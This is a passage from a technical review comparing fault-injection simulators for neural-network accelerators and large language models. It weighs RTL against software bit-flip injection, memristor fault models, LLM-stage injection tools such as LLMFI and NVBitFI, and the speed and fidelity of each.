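The order of the networks changes too. In software, DeiT-T looks almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2, but in RTL that gap nearly disappears, with DeiT-T at 0.91% and MobileNetV2 at 1.00%. The paper gives no error margins for these figures, and with only 640 images the remaining difference could be due to chance. The reversal is clearer between ResNeXt64 and GoogLeNet. ResNeXt64 is slightly more vulnerable in software, but in RTL GoogLeNet is three times as vulnerable as ResNeXt64.

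This matters because people often defend software injection by saying that it at least ranks designs correctly. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos found similar reversals on ordinary processors. In their full-system simulations, a sorting program was almost twice as vulnerable as a hashing program, but software-level injection ranked them in the opposite order. They also tested a software technique for detecting faults. It reduced vulnerability by a factor of up to 3.8 when measured at the higher levels, but increased it by up to 30% for some programs in the full system.

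### Where the faults disappear

Some faults never affect the array's output. A corrupted weight has no effect if the PE multiplies it by a zero activation, and many activations are zero in networks that use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A weight that enters on the left passes through more PEs than one already near the right edge, so it is more likely to be multiplied by a non-zero activation. Faults in the first columns were therefore the most likely to reach the layer's output. A bit flip can also have no effect because it hits a register that holds no useful data at the time. In the 2×2 example, four PEs run for four cycles, which gives 16 slots, but they compute only eight products, so half of the slots are idle.

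Other faults disappear or shrink when the network converts its results back to 8 bits. The array adds up products in 32-bit registers, and the next step scales the total down, rounds it and clips it to the 8-bit range. For example, a total of 5,000 divided by 256 is about 19.5, which rounds to 20. Flipping a bit worth 4 changes the total to 5,004, which still gives 20. Flipping a bit worth about a million gives a result of over 4,000, which clipping reduces to 127, so the output is still wrong but by far less.

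Clipping can also remove a large error completely, for instance when the correct and wrong totals both lie below the lower limit. In a sample log from the code repository published by Tonetto and colleagues, a flip in bit 27 disappeared at this step. A software injector that flips a bit in the finished 8-bit output bypasses all these steps.

In *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024), Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues studied the same effects with 10 million RTL runs on small arrays. Faults in the 32-bit registers, which made up most of the flip-flops, caused the largest output errors. Faults in 8-bit registers ahead of the accumulator mostly caused small errors, because later scaling shrinks them.

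An average AVF hides such differences between registers. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, a follow-up by the same group, up to about 25% of faults in the accumulator registers changed the answer of a simple three-layer MNIST network, while faults in most 8-bit registers had little effect. With LeNet on the same data, the worst figure was about 2.5%.

### How far the fivefold gap generalises

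The size of the gap depends partly on the baseline. According to the documentation by Tonetto and colleagues, the software mode performs only "naive" random bit flips in tensors. The comparison therefore shows how much this method overestimates vulnerability, but the finding may not apply to every software model. A model derived from the hardware design, like FIdelity's, could come much closer to the hardware-level result.

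In the FIdelity study, naive bit flips instead underestimated NVDLA's failure rate, probably mainly because they left out global control registers. This does not conflict with ENFOR-SA's result, because ENFOR-SA simulates only the mesh, which has no such registers. Software injection can overestimate the array's vulnerability and still underestimate the whole chip's.

The mesh is also a small part of the chip. Genc and colleagues report that in a sample Gemmini layout, a 16×16 array takes up 11.3% of the area, the two on-chip memories 67.1% and the processor core 16.6%. Unprotected memory can cause most failures. When Cai, Kiamarzi and colleagues (2026) injected faults into a complete vector-processor cluster at RTL in *Not All Faults Are Equal*, the cluster's local memory accounted for at least 75% of the sensitivity to flipped storage bits.

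Concentrating on the array still makes sense. Omland, Peng and colleagues point out in *API-based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN-Accelerators* that error correction for a large memory needs relatively little extra area, while protecting thousands of small buffers and arithmetic units needs a lot. On a chip with well-protected memories, most of the remaining data errors may therefore originate in the array. An AVF for the mesh helps designers decide how to protect the mesh, but it isn't the failure probability of the whole accelerator.

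ENFOR-SA's published vulnerability figures also cover only one array family and one array size. Size can matter because a larger array lets a faulty value pass through more PEs. In experiments by Omland and colleagues, flipping one buffer bit per inference lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.76 to 0.96 percentage points when the hardware multiplied 8×8 blocks, and by 1.05 to 1.12 points with 32×32 blocks.

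### Permanent faults and channel-level simulation

The one-tile method works because a transient fault affects only one tile. A permanent fault affects every tile that the broken PE helps compute, in every layer, so the whole network would have to be simulated in hardware detail. ENFOR-SA takes 5.86 seconds to simulate ResNet50's first layer, which accounts for about 3% of the network's multiplications. At that rate, the whole network would take more than three minutes per image, and testing one permanent fault on 10,000 images would take over three weeks.

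Pappalardo, Ruospo and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem with an earlier cross-layer simulator, described in *A Fault Injection Framework for AI Hardware Accelerators*. They simulated one channel of one convolutional layer at RTL and the rest of the network in software. They injected stuck bits at the inputs of a PE, but only in the first layer of LeNet-5. They acknowledge that such a fault is permanent only if the array processes just the first layer. If the array processes every layer, the simulated fault is in effect temporary.

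Each of their largest experiments used 15,000 faults and 100 images. At 2 seconds per simulation, a conventional RTL campaign would have taken about 35 days, and theirs took about 3. Part of this twelvefold gain came from running simulations in parallel rather than from the cross-layer method. Simulating one channel also takes far more work than simulating one tile. But the experiments support one of ENFOR-SA's findings with a different array and type of fault. Stuck bits in the weight inputs did more harm near the top of the array, where the weights entered, because more PEs then received the wrong value.

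### Recomputing a block without simulating hardware

For some faults, even a single tile of RTL simulation is unnecessary. Omland and colleagues, whose work HDFIT builds on, let the normal software library do the full matrix multiplication and then correct only the affected block. If a fault changes a block of weights from B to B′ while the array multiplies it by the activations A, the faulty result is

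C′ = C − A·B + A·B′

where C is the correct result from the library. The correction needs two small multiplications. A ResNet-50 inference normally took 104 milliseconds, and injecting a fault added between practically nothing and 11%, depending on the block size. The paper reports a speed-up of around 100,000 times over full hardware simulation.

The formula works for a fault in a buffer because the array still calculates correctly, but on a wrong number. No such formula exists for a flipped propagate bit or a fault inside a multiplier, so Omland and colleagues would simulate the affected block in hardware detail. ENFOR-SA does this for every fault, which is simpler and adds little time.

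*LLM-PRISM* (2026) does the hardware simulation only once, collecting more than 6,000 error patterns from RTL simulations of Nvidia's H100 graphics processor and then injecting them in software. This suits long workloads, but a pattern recorded with one set of inputs may differ from the one the same fault would produce with another.

### Emulating the chip on an FPGA

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that users can configure to behave like another digital circuit. In *Late Breaking Result*, Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina (2025) put a version of the NVDLA accelerator with 64 multipliers on an FPGA and added logic that can replace any multiplier's output with zero or another constant. The accelerator classified CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-18 at 217 inferences per second, and the fault logic did not slow it down.

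This approach handles permanent faults well, since every multiplication in every layer passes through the faulty hardware. At 217 inferences per second, the campaign of 30 million inferences from the start of this report would take about 38 hours. The faults are much less detailed than ENFOR-SA's, though. They affect only multiplier outputs, so the published experiments don't cover faults in control bits, accumulators or the registers that pass data along.

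Masar and colleagues describe FPGA emulation as an order of magnitude faster than software, based on a comparison with a software simulator that models the array's data flow and ran 5.8 simulations per second for just two convolutional layers. The FPGA was only 2.5 times faster than ordinary ResNet-18 inference on one thread of a desktop processor, and about 1.2 times faster than on four threads. Its main advantage over plain software injection is therefore that the faults go through a real accelerator design.

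### When the whole chip has to be simulated

Some failures involve the interaction between parts of a chip, so there is no single tile to isolate. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (Sotiropoulos, Neu et al., 2026) studies a neural network that runs on an FPGA at Belle II, a particle-physics experiment, and helps decide within microseconds which collisions to record. The researchers were mainly concerned about faults that stop the data flow or make the output unreadable. ENFOR-SA could not show these failures, because its adapters replace the circuits that deliver data to the mesh and collect the results.

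The design has 211,245 signals. Sotiropoulos and colleagues estimated that testing them all with one fault per run would take about 488 days, or about 200 seconds per signal, even with parallel simulations. They instead injected many faults into each run, at an average interval of 1,846 nanoseconds, the time the design needs to process one input. They injected 1.44 million faults this way, but at a rate several orders of magnitude above the real one. Only 0.02% of the runs with faults across the full design passed. The results can therefore show which parts fail sooner than others, but not how often the trigger would fail at the experiment.

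Even the relative results depended on where the researchers looked for failures. A stalled stage may take time to affect the final output, and more faults arrive in the meantime. When faults hit the preprocessing stage at the full rate, the average time to failure was 142 microseconds with the existing checks and 30 microseconds with monitors between the stages.

Full simulation takes even longer for larger chips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a campaign that injected faults into a commercial-class graphics processor at gate level, one step more detailed than RTL. The campaign took more than three million simulator hours, or over 340 years on a single simulator, although it ran small test programs instead of complete neural networks. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors, so the software fault model that needs the least compute, a single-bit flip,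 would have missed most of the patterns.

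## Injecting faults into large language models

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so one answer takes many passes through the network. These repeated passes and the model's size strain fault injectors built for image classifiers.

Sending one token through a model with 3.8 billion parameters takes roughly 3.8 billion multiplications, about as many as ResNet50 needs for an image. At the speed of ENFOR-SA's simulated 8×8 array, full RTL simulation would take about three minutes per token, or two days for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Even without RTL simulation, a multiple-choice question can take 0.9 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, the campaign of 30 million inferences from the start of this report would take about ten months.

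Statistical sampling helps less for large language models than for classifiers, because the sample-size formula assumes that each run has two outcomes, and a page of generated text can be wrong in many ways. The required number of faults does stay near 16,600, even for a model whose weights contain 61 billion bits.

### How one wrong token affects the rest

In the prefill stage, the model processes the whole prompt. For every token, it computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers it uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones, and stores them in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. It then produces the first token of its answer. In the decoding stage, the model adds the key and value of the token it has just produced to the cache and produces the next token.

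At each generation step, the last layer scores every possible token. Suppose the correct token scores 5.0 and the runner-up 4.8. A fault that raises the runner-up's score by 0.1 leaves the choice unchanged, but one that raises it by 0.3 puts the wrong token into the answer. The model then continues from text that includes the wrong token. If that token is a number in a calculation, every later calculation step that uses it is wrong too.

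A fault can also corrupt a key or value without changing the current token. The damaged entry stays in the cache and can cause errors several tokens later. An injector that checks only the current token would count this fault as masked.

### LLMFI controls the stage as well as the place

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) presents LLMFI, an application-level injector for PyTorch that lets the user choose the stage of generation in which a fault occurs. It uses the same kind of hooks as PyTorchFI. For a computation fault, the hook flips a bit in a layer's output. For a memory fault, it flips a bit in a weight just before the layer uses it.

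The user describes each fault in a configuration file, and three parts of the program carry it out. The injector sets the type of fault and the bit it affects. The inspector searches the model's structure for the target, which can be a whole block of layers or a single matrix multiplication inside it. The scheduler delays the fault until the chosen stage or a particular decoding step.

LLMFI makes this timing possible by replacing the usual generation routine with its own loop. The loop separates prefill, which fills the cache, from a "first-token" pass, which processes only the last token of the prompt and produces the first token of the answer.

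LLMFI also switches off random sampling and always takes the token with the highest score. Chatbots often pick the next token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely, so two fault-free runs can give different answers. Without this randomness, any difference between a faulty run and a fault-free one must come from the fault. However, the results cover only this way of choosing tokens. With random sampling, a fault too small to change which token scores highest could still change the answer by altering the probabilities.

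LLMFI adds only about 10% to the response time for short answers and 10–15% for long ones. A question that took 780–840 milliseconds without LLMFI took 870–920 with it. The separate first-token pass causes part of the delay, and the hooks, which check the current stage each time, cause the rest.

### Results by stage

Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), DeepSeek-7B-chat (6.9 billion) and Gemma-7B (8.5 billion) on 13 tasks. Nine are multiple-choice or yes/no tests, two of them multilingual. The other four require the model to write solutions to mathematics or programming problems. They flipped one bit at a random location in each run and did ten runs per question and setting. The study took about 3,000 GPU hours.

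The table gives the average accuracy of the three models on four of the tasks, in percent:

| Task | No fault | Fault type | Prefill | First token | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (multiple choice) | 76.31 | Computation | 75.73 | 73.41 | 76.22 |
| | | Memory | 74.93 | 75.82 | 76.31 |
| BoolQ (yes/no) | 83.71 | Computation | 82.81 | 79.47 | 83.71 |
| | | Memory | 82.05 | 83.12 | 83.71 |
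| GSM8K (mathematics) | 61.22 | Computation | 60.39 | 59.97 | 60.47 |
| | | Memory | 59.29 | 59.02 | 60.23 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.43 | Computation | 40.18 | 38.48 | 41.99 |
| | | Memory | 38.23 | 37.43 | 41.85 |

Faults during decoding did practically no harm on ARC and BoolQ because the first token is scored as the answer, and later faults cannot change it. On the same two tasks, computation faults did by far the most damage in the pass that generates the first token.

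The figures measure the harm per fault, so the first token is not necessarily the main source of failures in a real system. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the first-token pass does about a thousandth of the work of prefill, and a fault at a random moment would seldom hit it. Estimating the overall failure rate would require weighting each stage by its running time, as FIdelity does for layers.

In the written tasks, memory faults generally did more harm than computation faults. A flipped weight stays wrong for the rest of the answer, while a flipped activation affects one pass directly and later ones only through the cache or a wrong token. By this explanation, flipping a weight in prefill should do more harm than flipping it at the first token, because the earlier flip also damages the cache. Yet in all four written tasks, accuracy was slightly lower when the weight flipped at the first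 token. The differences are below one percentage point, so they could be noise.

The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs during decoding, and faults in early steps were harder to recover from than faults in later ones. For one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. At nearly all of these steps the answer almost always stayed correct, but at two of them accuracy fell by up to 10%. They suspect that these two steps produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as numbers. A campaign that picks decoding steps at random would mostly miss such steps.

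Faults injected directly into the key-value cache lowered accuracy on ARC by only 0.23 to 0.78 points on average, but the effect varied widely between layers. In Phi, accuracy was 82.50% with faults in the layer 8 cache and 73.33% with faults in the layer 9 cache. The study gives no firm explanation for the variation.

### Results by layer and number format

These models consist of about 30 similar blocks in a row. When LLMFI injected computation faults into the first-token pass of Phi on ARC, accuracy stayed between 81.26% and 82.21% for faults in the first 29 blocks and fell to between 80.16% and 80.39% for faults in the last three. An error in an early block passes through many more layers, which can dampen it before it reaches the output.

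The "down projection", a matrix multiplication that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one, was the most sensitive part of the last block. Faults there lowered Phi's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.00% to 76.78%. The matching multiplication that expands the list was the least sensitive. Huang and colleagues conclude that errors become diluted when the list is expanded and concentrated when it is compressed.

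However, LLMFI flips the bit in a layer's output, so a fault in the down projection appears after the compression. A simpler explanation is that the down projection's output goes almost straight to the end of the network, while an error in the expanded list must first pass through the down projection, where it is one of thousands of inputs.

The position of the bit mattered much more than the block. The models ran in float16, which has five exponent bits. Flipping the top exponent bit lowered Phi's accuracy on BoolQ to 62.79%. For the other bits, the reported range is 80.46% to 92.89%. The upper figure is well above the fault-free accuracy and may be a misprint.

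Among number formats, quantized integers recovered best, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Float16 and bfloat16 both have 16 bits, but bfloat16 uses more of them (eight) for the exponent. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768 in float16 and about 1.7 × 10³⁸ in bfloat16. Float32 has the same exponent range as bfloat16, but a random flip hits its top exponent bit only once in 32 times instead of once in 16, which probably explains why it did better.

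Running only Phi's down projections in 8-bit integers reduced the accuracy lost on ARC to first-token faults from 3.44 to 1.38 points. It also lowered accuracy by 0.81 points when there was no fault, so the change improves accuracy overall only where faults are frequent.

The largest model tested was Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 41.9 billion parameters, only some of which it uses for each token. Memory faults in prefill lowered its ARC score by 0.66 points, compared with 1.38 for the ordinary Phi model, because many of the flipped weights were not in use. Computation faults harmed both models about equally.

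### Injecting into GPU instructions

LLMFI can corrupt only numbers that PyTorch handles. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* also covers values such as memory addresses and loop counters, because its tool, NVBitFI, works on the instructions of the running program:

1. A profiling run records the GPU routines that the model calls and the instructions they execute.
2. The tool picks an instruction at random, then one of its input registers and a bit in that register.
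3. The model runs again on the real graphics processor, and the tool flips the bit when it reaches that instruction.
4. The researchers note whether the program crashed and whether any token differs from the fault-free output.

The six models, two versions each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, have 124 million to 3.21 billion parameters and are much smaller than LLMFI's. The main experiments used 3,000 to 5,000 runs per model, and the experiments on what makes a model vulnerable took about 1,750 GPU hours. Summarising even one news article involved trillions of instructions, so the researchers tested single questions or passages instead of whole test sets. The results could therefore depend on which example they chose, whereas LLMFI averages over complete benchmarks.

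Averaged over the six models, a single fault led to a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of causing either outcome, eight faults would do so in 85.9% of runs, so the faults hardly seem to interact.

Most of these events were crashes. In a separate experiment with 3,000 single-fault runs per model, the study found 200 silent errors. If that is the total for all six models, about 1.1% of faults silently changed the output. Over 90% of the crashes came from causes such as an address outside the permitted memory or an invalid register. LLMFI has no counterpart for these causes, because an activation with a wrong value is still a valid number.

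Address errors can also be silent. In one example, a flipped address bit made the processor write a correct result to the wrong place in memory. Address errors caused 11% of the silent corruptions, and wrong numerical values caused the other 89%. On this evidence, injection into activations covers the main source of silent errors but misses nearly all crashes. A chatbot crash may only mean repeating the request, but in a system that has to respond in time, a crash can matter as much as a wrong answer.

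### Where the studies agree and disagree

Both studies find that flips in the top exponent bit cause the most silent errors. With NVBitFI, flipping bit 30, the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number, silently changed the output in 23.4% of GPT-2 runs and 24.2% of Llama runs. The rate was below 1% for the low-order bits. Crashes were spread far more evenly across the bits, since a flip in almost any position can corrupt an address. Protecting only the exponent would therefore prevent many wrong answers but few crashes.

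The results conflict on which layers are most sensitive to faults. LLMFI finds that the last blocks are, while in the NVBitFI study the first layer of the larger Llama model was the most sensitive, with an error rate near 0.3, and GPT-2-large had peaks throughout. This may be partly because LLMFI counts wrong answers, whereas the NVBitFI study counts any changed token.

The NVBitFI layer results are also based on few wrong outputs. At a silent error rate of 1.1%, 5,000 runs would produce about 55, or one or two for each of GPT-2-large's 36 layers. LLMFI's finding is better supported, though it applies to one stage and a fixed kind of fault.

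The output layer, which computes the scores for all possible tokens, was the most vulnerable component in all six models tested with NVBitFI. This fits LLMFI's result that errors near the end of the network have less chance to fade. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, which covers models with up to 8 billion parameters, seems to contradict this pattern. It found that the attention layers and the blocks' other large matrices were more sensitive than the output layer.

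The difference may arise because the NVBitFI study measures the harm per error that reaches a component, while the hallucination study flips the same share of weight bits in each component. Larger components therefore receive more flips in the hallucination study, and the matrices outside attention typically hold over 60% of all parameters.

The same study sorts the damaged answers by type, which is not possible from accuracy scores alone. At low error rates, the models mostly wrote fluent text with faulty reasoning. At higher rates, some drifted into another language or stopped early, and finally they produced strings of meaningless tokens. The change was abrupt in the programming task, where all the damaged answers were meaningless tokens at error rates above 10⁻⁹. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, that rate is about 128 flipped bits. Huang and colleagues also saw DeepSeek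 switch from English to Chinese after a fault.

Findings differ on whether harder tasks are more fragile. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) found that faults did more harm to tasks with more complex reasoning. In the NVBitFI study, GSM8K was among the more robust tasks, and language modelling and summarisation were the most fragile. But GSM8K has a single final answer that can survive some changed words, and the researchers used a question that the model already answered correctly. Sun and colleagues also caution that overall accuracy can make a model look resilient when its outputs are damaged.

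### GoldenTransformer

*GoldenTransformer* focuses more on being easy to extend. It has separate modules for injection, faults, test runs, measurements and plots, and users can write new fault types as small Python classes. Besides flipping bits, it can add noise to weights and activations, corrupt the mask that controls which tokens the model can attend to, or switch off parts of the attention mechanism. Every fault has an adjustable severity, and the tool can restore the original weights afterwards.

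The published tests are small demonstrations. One test injected bit flips into ten GPT-2 layers, one layer at a time, while the model processed 100 lines of text cut to 32 tokens each. Only one layer showed a statistically significant effect, which could be chance with ten layers tested. The test also flipped only fraction bits, not the exponent bits that cause most of the damage in the other studies. It is therefore not evidence that GPT-2 tolerates bit flips in general.

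### Checks against hardware

None of these tools comes with a comparison against RTL simulation or a chip with real faults. Huang and colleagues justify LLMFI's fault model by its common use in earlier research. The NVBitFI study runs on a real graphics processor, which makes the instructions realistic, but the faults are artificial. The study also checks an approximate formula for vulnerability against its own injections, which tests the formula but not the fault model. The GoldenTransformer paper leaves real hardware to future work.

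This gap could be large. ENFOR-SA found that, for two vision transformers, bit flips in software overstated the vulnerability of a systolic array almost elevenfold because the hardware masked many faults. Language models use the same kind of layers, so LLMFI's figures could similarly overstate the vulnerability of such an array. ENFOR-SA's one-tile method could test this on a model of any size.

Independent single flips may also be the wrong pattern to inject. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* reports that errors in a simulated graphics processor had dependencies between bits and between locations. Error correction in a data-centre card's main memory normally repairs a single flipped bit, so LLMFI's memory faults are more relevant to unprotected memories on the chip. Phi's average accuracy over all 13 tasks was 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two flips in the same weight, which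 simple error correction cannot repair.

Studies of training offer more realistic evidence. *LLM-PRISM* uses error patterns from RTL simulation to study permanent faults during training, and *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compares training on healthy machines with training on machines that actually produce silent errors. Neither paper validates an injector for text generation, where an error spreads through tokens and the cache instead of through weight updates.

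### Memristor faults in language models

The closest memristor study tested language models with up to 350 million parameters. In *Row-Column Hybrid Grouping for Fault-Resilient Multi-Bit Weight Representation on IMC Arrays*, Jeon, Yeon and colleagues (2025) assigned stuck-at faults to individual ReRAM cells, calculated the weights the damaged cells would represent, and ran OPT-125M and OPT-350M in PyTorch with those weights.

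In the conventional layout, four cells store one weight. Each cell holds a value from 0 to 3, and these values are multiplied by 64, 16, 4 and 1 and then added. A weight of 52 is stored as 0, 3, 1, 0. If the first cell sticks at 3 and the third at 0, the cells hold 3, 3, 0, 0, and the weight becomes 240. An injector that flips one bit of the weight could not produce this change.

In tests by Jeon and colleagues, the perplexity of OPT-125M on a standard text collection rose from 27.67 to 460.55 when 1.75% of cells were stuck at low resistance and 9.04% at high resistance. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. For OPT-350M, it rose only from 22.01 to 38.00. Spreading each weight over two rows of cells, which reduces the effect of any single cell, kept perplexity at 32.17 for OPT-125M and 23.3 for OPT-350M. They did not test larger models because these would not fit into typical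 arrays.

This simulation locates each fault in a cell but, unlike X-Fault, does not follow the operations on the cells. Doing so for a language model would be very slow. Even with binary weights, OPT-125M would need about 750 million gate steps per token, or 12.5 minutes at a million steps per second.

Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated a much larger model, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, on ReRAM arrays, using statistical models of programming errors, read noise and drift but no stuck cells. With 6-bit output converters, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 74.4% to 27.0% one day after programming. Mathematically rearranging the weights and inputs, without retraining, brought it back to 72.2%. Injecting faults without that correction would reveal little, because 27.0% is already close to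 the 25% expected from guessing on four-way multiple choice, so accuracy could hardly fall further.

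## How the simulators compare on fidelity and speed

The simulators differ in speed, detail, the networks they ran, the baselines they were timed against and the references used to check their faults. The table compares them on each of these points.

| Simulator | Where the fault is placed | Largest model and dataset | Speed and its baseline | Fidelity checked against | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
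| Circuit simulation (Spectre) | A component in the netlist | 4,528 parameters, 8×8-pixel digits | Serves as the baseline for faster models | Serves as the reference for faster models | Any effect missing from the device models |
| RxNN | Nowhere; it models healthy arrays | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than circuit simulation | HSPICE, within 0.28% | Stuck and non-linear devices |
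| X-Fault | One memristor | Small binary network, part of MNIST | No figure | No check reported | Partial switching, drift, device variation |
| FLIM | Results of a binary layer | Binary networks with up to 62.4 million parameters, ImageNet | 29,375 times faster than X-Fault, or 66,754 with a graphics card | X-Fault, for the placement of faults only | Gates and memristor states |
| Ares | Bits of weights and activations | ResNet50, ImageNet | Up to 3.5 times slower than normal inference | A real chip with failing weight memory, 12% average difference | Arithmetic and control logic |
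| FIdelity | Software values matched to a register | ResNet50 on ImageNet, YOLO on COCO | Over 10,000 times faster than RTL | 60,000 RTL injections | Exact values for some control faults |
| ENFOR-SA | One register bit in a simulated array | ResNeXt with 88.8 million parameters, ImageNet | 199 to 1,156 times faster than a full simulated chip | HDFIT, identical outputs | Memories and the rest of the chip |
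| LLMFI | Weights and activations at a chosen stage | Phi-3.5-MoE with 41.9 billion parameters, ARC | 10–15% slower than normal inference | No check reported | Registers, addresses and most crashes |

None of the checks used the largest network in its row. The chip that Reagen and colleagues compared with Ares ran a three-layer MNIST network, FIdelity's RTL runs covered single layers, and the comparison of ENFOR-SA with HDFIT used random matrices. Calling these tools accurate for large networks therefore means assuming that a fault behaves the same way in a larger computation. This assumption is reasonable for a single layer, but less so for a whole network, where the fault's effect passes through many more layers.

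### Speed-ups with different baselines

ENFOR-SA's speed-up factor in the table isn't comparable with the much larger ones for RxNN, FLIM and FIdelity, because each factor is measured against a different slower program. That program is circuit simulation for RxNN, X-Fault for FLIM, and a complete simulated chip with a processor core and caches for ENFOR-SA. The X-Fault paper gives no run time relative to circuit simulation, so FLIM's factor can't be converted into RxNN's.

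A simulator's apparent speed can depend heavily on the baseline. Tonetto and colleagues report that ENFOR-SA is on average 569 times faster than simulating the full chip, twice as fast as HDFIT and 6% slower than software injection. The FPGA emulator built by Masar and colleagues ran about 37 times as many simulations per second as the software simulator they chose for comparison, but was only 2.5 times faster than ordinary inference on one processor thread.

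For planning a campaign, a more useful measure is the slowdown relative to a normal run of the same network. It is about 2.5 times for RxNN once the arrays have been solved, at most 3.5 times for Ares and 1.1 to 1.15 times for LLMFI. ENFOR-SA adds 6% to software injection, which usually adds little. For FLIM, Staudigl and colleagues also timed unmodified Larq as a lower limit, although they emphasise the speedup over X-Fault. The fast simulators are close by this measure, so the choice between them should depend mainly on what they leave out.

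### Which speed comparisons are fair

A fair comparison uses the same network, inputs, faults and machine for both programs. The comparison of ENFOR-SA with HDFIT comes closest to this, since both simulated the same array and produced identical faulty outputs. Comparing the speed of ENFOR-SA with that of software injection is also fair, because both campaigns used the same networks and the same number of faults per layer.

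The comparison between FIdelity and RTL simulation is fair for the six layers tested, but not for whole networks. FLIM's speedup over X-Fault is extrapolated, but the gap is four orders of magnitude, so this hardly affects the conclusion that FLIM is much faster. The comparison between RxNN's crossbar model and circuit simulation is fair for healthy arrays, but the total for a fault campaign must also include the time to solve each damaged array.

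*Modeling and simulating in-memory memristive deep learning systems* (Lammie, Xiang and Rahimi Azghadi, 2022) compares three memristor simulators on the same computer, using the same image classifier and dataset. IBM's Analog Hardware Acceleration Kit was the fastest, while MemTorch, the researchers' own simulator, took about ten times as long as NeuroSim. They attribute much of MemTorch's slowness to how it places weights in the crossbars.

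Even in this test, the simulators did not run exactly the same simulation. MemTorch and NeuroSim split the network into 16×16 crossbars, which the IBM kit could not do. MemTorch's devices had six conductance states, while NeuroSim's had 64 (6-bit precision). Lammie and colleagues did not compare accuracy, so the fastest simulator may have been faster because it simulated less.

### Why software injection came out both too low and too high

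He and colleagues found that naive software injection underestimated failures by up to 25 times. Tonetto and colleagues found that it overestimated them about fivefold. The two studies measured different things:

| | FIdelity | ENFOR-SA |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Failures of the accelerator in a billion hours | Probability that one fault changes the answer |
| Meaning of the factor | Largest gap among the workloads | Ratio of averages over ten networks |
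| Reference | FIdelity's software models, after a check against RTL | RTL simulation of the array |
| Registers | All flip-flops in NVDLA, including global control | Registers inside the multiply-accumulate units |
| Failure | Changed top prediction, lower quality score or breakdown | Changed top prediction |
| Masking | Idle hardware and the network, but none for active global control | Idle registers, zero activations, conversion to 8 bits and the network |

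Neither paper reconciles the two results, so the explanation has to be inferred, but the registers seem to matter most. Naive injection is too pessimistic about faults in an array, which often disappear before they reach the software. It also leaves out faults in global control registers, and because these often ruin a whole layer, the omission makes it too optimistic. The result for a complete chip depends on which effect is larger.

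A rough calculation shows that both errors can occur on one chip. In FIdelity's 60,000 RTL injections, 1,628 faults in global control registers had an effect, and the network later masked about 9.5% of such faults. If the injections were spread evenly over the flip-flops, about 2.5% of all faults caused a failure through global control. Suppose that the other 88.7% of the flip-flops behaved like ENFOR-SA's array:

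| Network | Software estimate | Array only (RTL) | Whole chip (calculated) | Software estimate for the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt32 | 0.60% | 0.11% | 2.6% | 4.3 times too low |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 3.4% | 1.3 times too low |
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% | 3.3% | 3.0 times too high |

The software estimate is too high for the array in all three rows and too low for the chip in two of them. For an even more robust network, a software estimate of 0.1% would be about 25 times too low for the chip. These figures combine results from two unrelated accelerators, so they show only that the findings are compatible. But they suggest that control faults could make networks differ much less on a complete chip than in the array alone.

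### The same disagreement on graphics processors

*Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* reports errors in both directions. The researchers injected stuck bits at instruction level into the registers and arithmetic units of a graphics processor. They counted how often each stuck bit changed a value, then flipped bits in the network software at similar rates.

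At the highest rate, about one bit in 100,000, unprotected MobileNetV2 kept 66.56% accuracy with faults in its weights but only 34.32% with faults in the arithmetic units. ResNet18 showed the reverse, with 30.66% accuracy for weight faults and 67.27% for arithmetic faults. Matching the number of wrong bits therefore did not produce the same loss of accuracy, unlike in the Ares experiment, where the faults were in the weight memory itself.

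The study also tested three protections that limit how large a layer's outputs can become. These are the accuracies for ResNet18 at the same error rate:

| | Unprotected | Adaptive Clipper | Swap ReLU6 | Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 88.14% | 84.13% | 72.80% | 88.14% |
| Bit flips in weights | 30.66% | 41.26% | 30.64% | 43.92% |
| Stuck bits in arithmetic units | 67.27% | 50.35% | 71.70% | 42.53% |

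Ranger gave the best result with faulty weights, but with faulty arithmetic units it gave the worst result and did more harm than using no protection. A designer who tested only faulty weights would choose Ranger without finding this problem.

The evidence that the ranking of protections changes with the injection level is stronger than the evidence that any particular protection is best. For MobileNetV2, Adaptive Clipper is the best protection at instruction level and Swap ReLU6 is the best at application level according to the paper's results section, but its conclusion reverses the two. Instruction-level injection is closer to the hardware than application-level injection, but it is still an approximation, and the study did not check it against RTL or a damaged chip.

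### Rankings on ordinary processors

Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos made a larger comparison on ordinary processors. They simulated four Arm processor designs at the microarchitectural level and ran ten programs on each, including a sort, a hash function and image filters. For each program on each design, they injected 2,000 faults into each of five storage structures, or 400,000 faults in total. They then repeated the measurement, placing faults directly in the registers and memory that a program uses.

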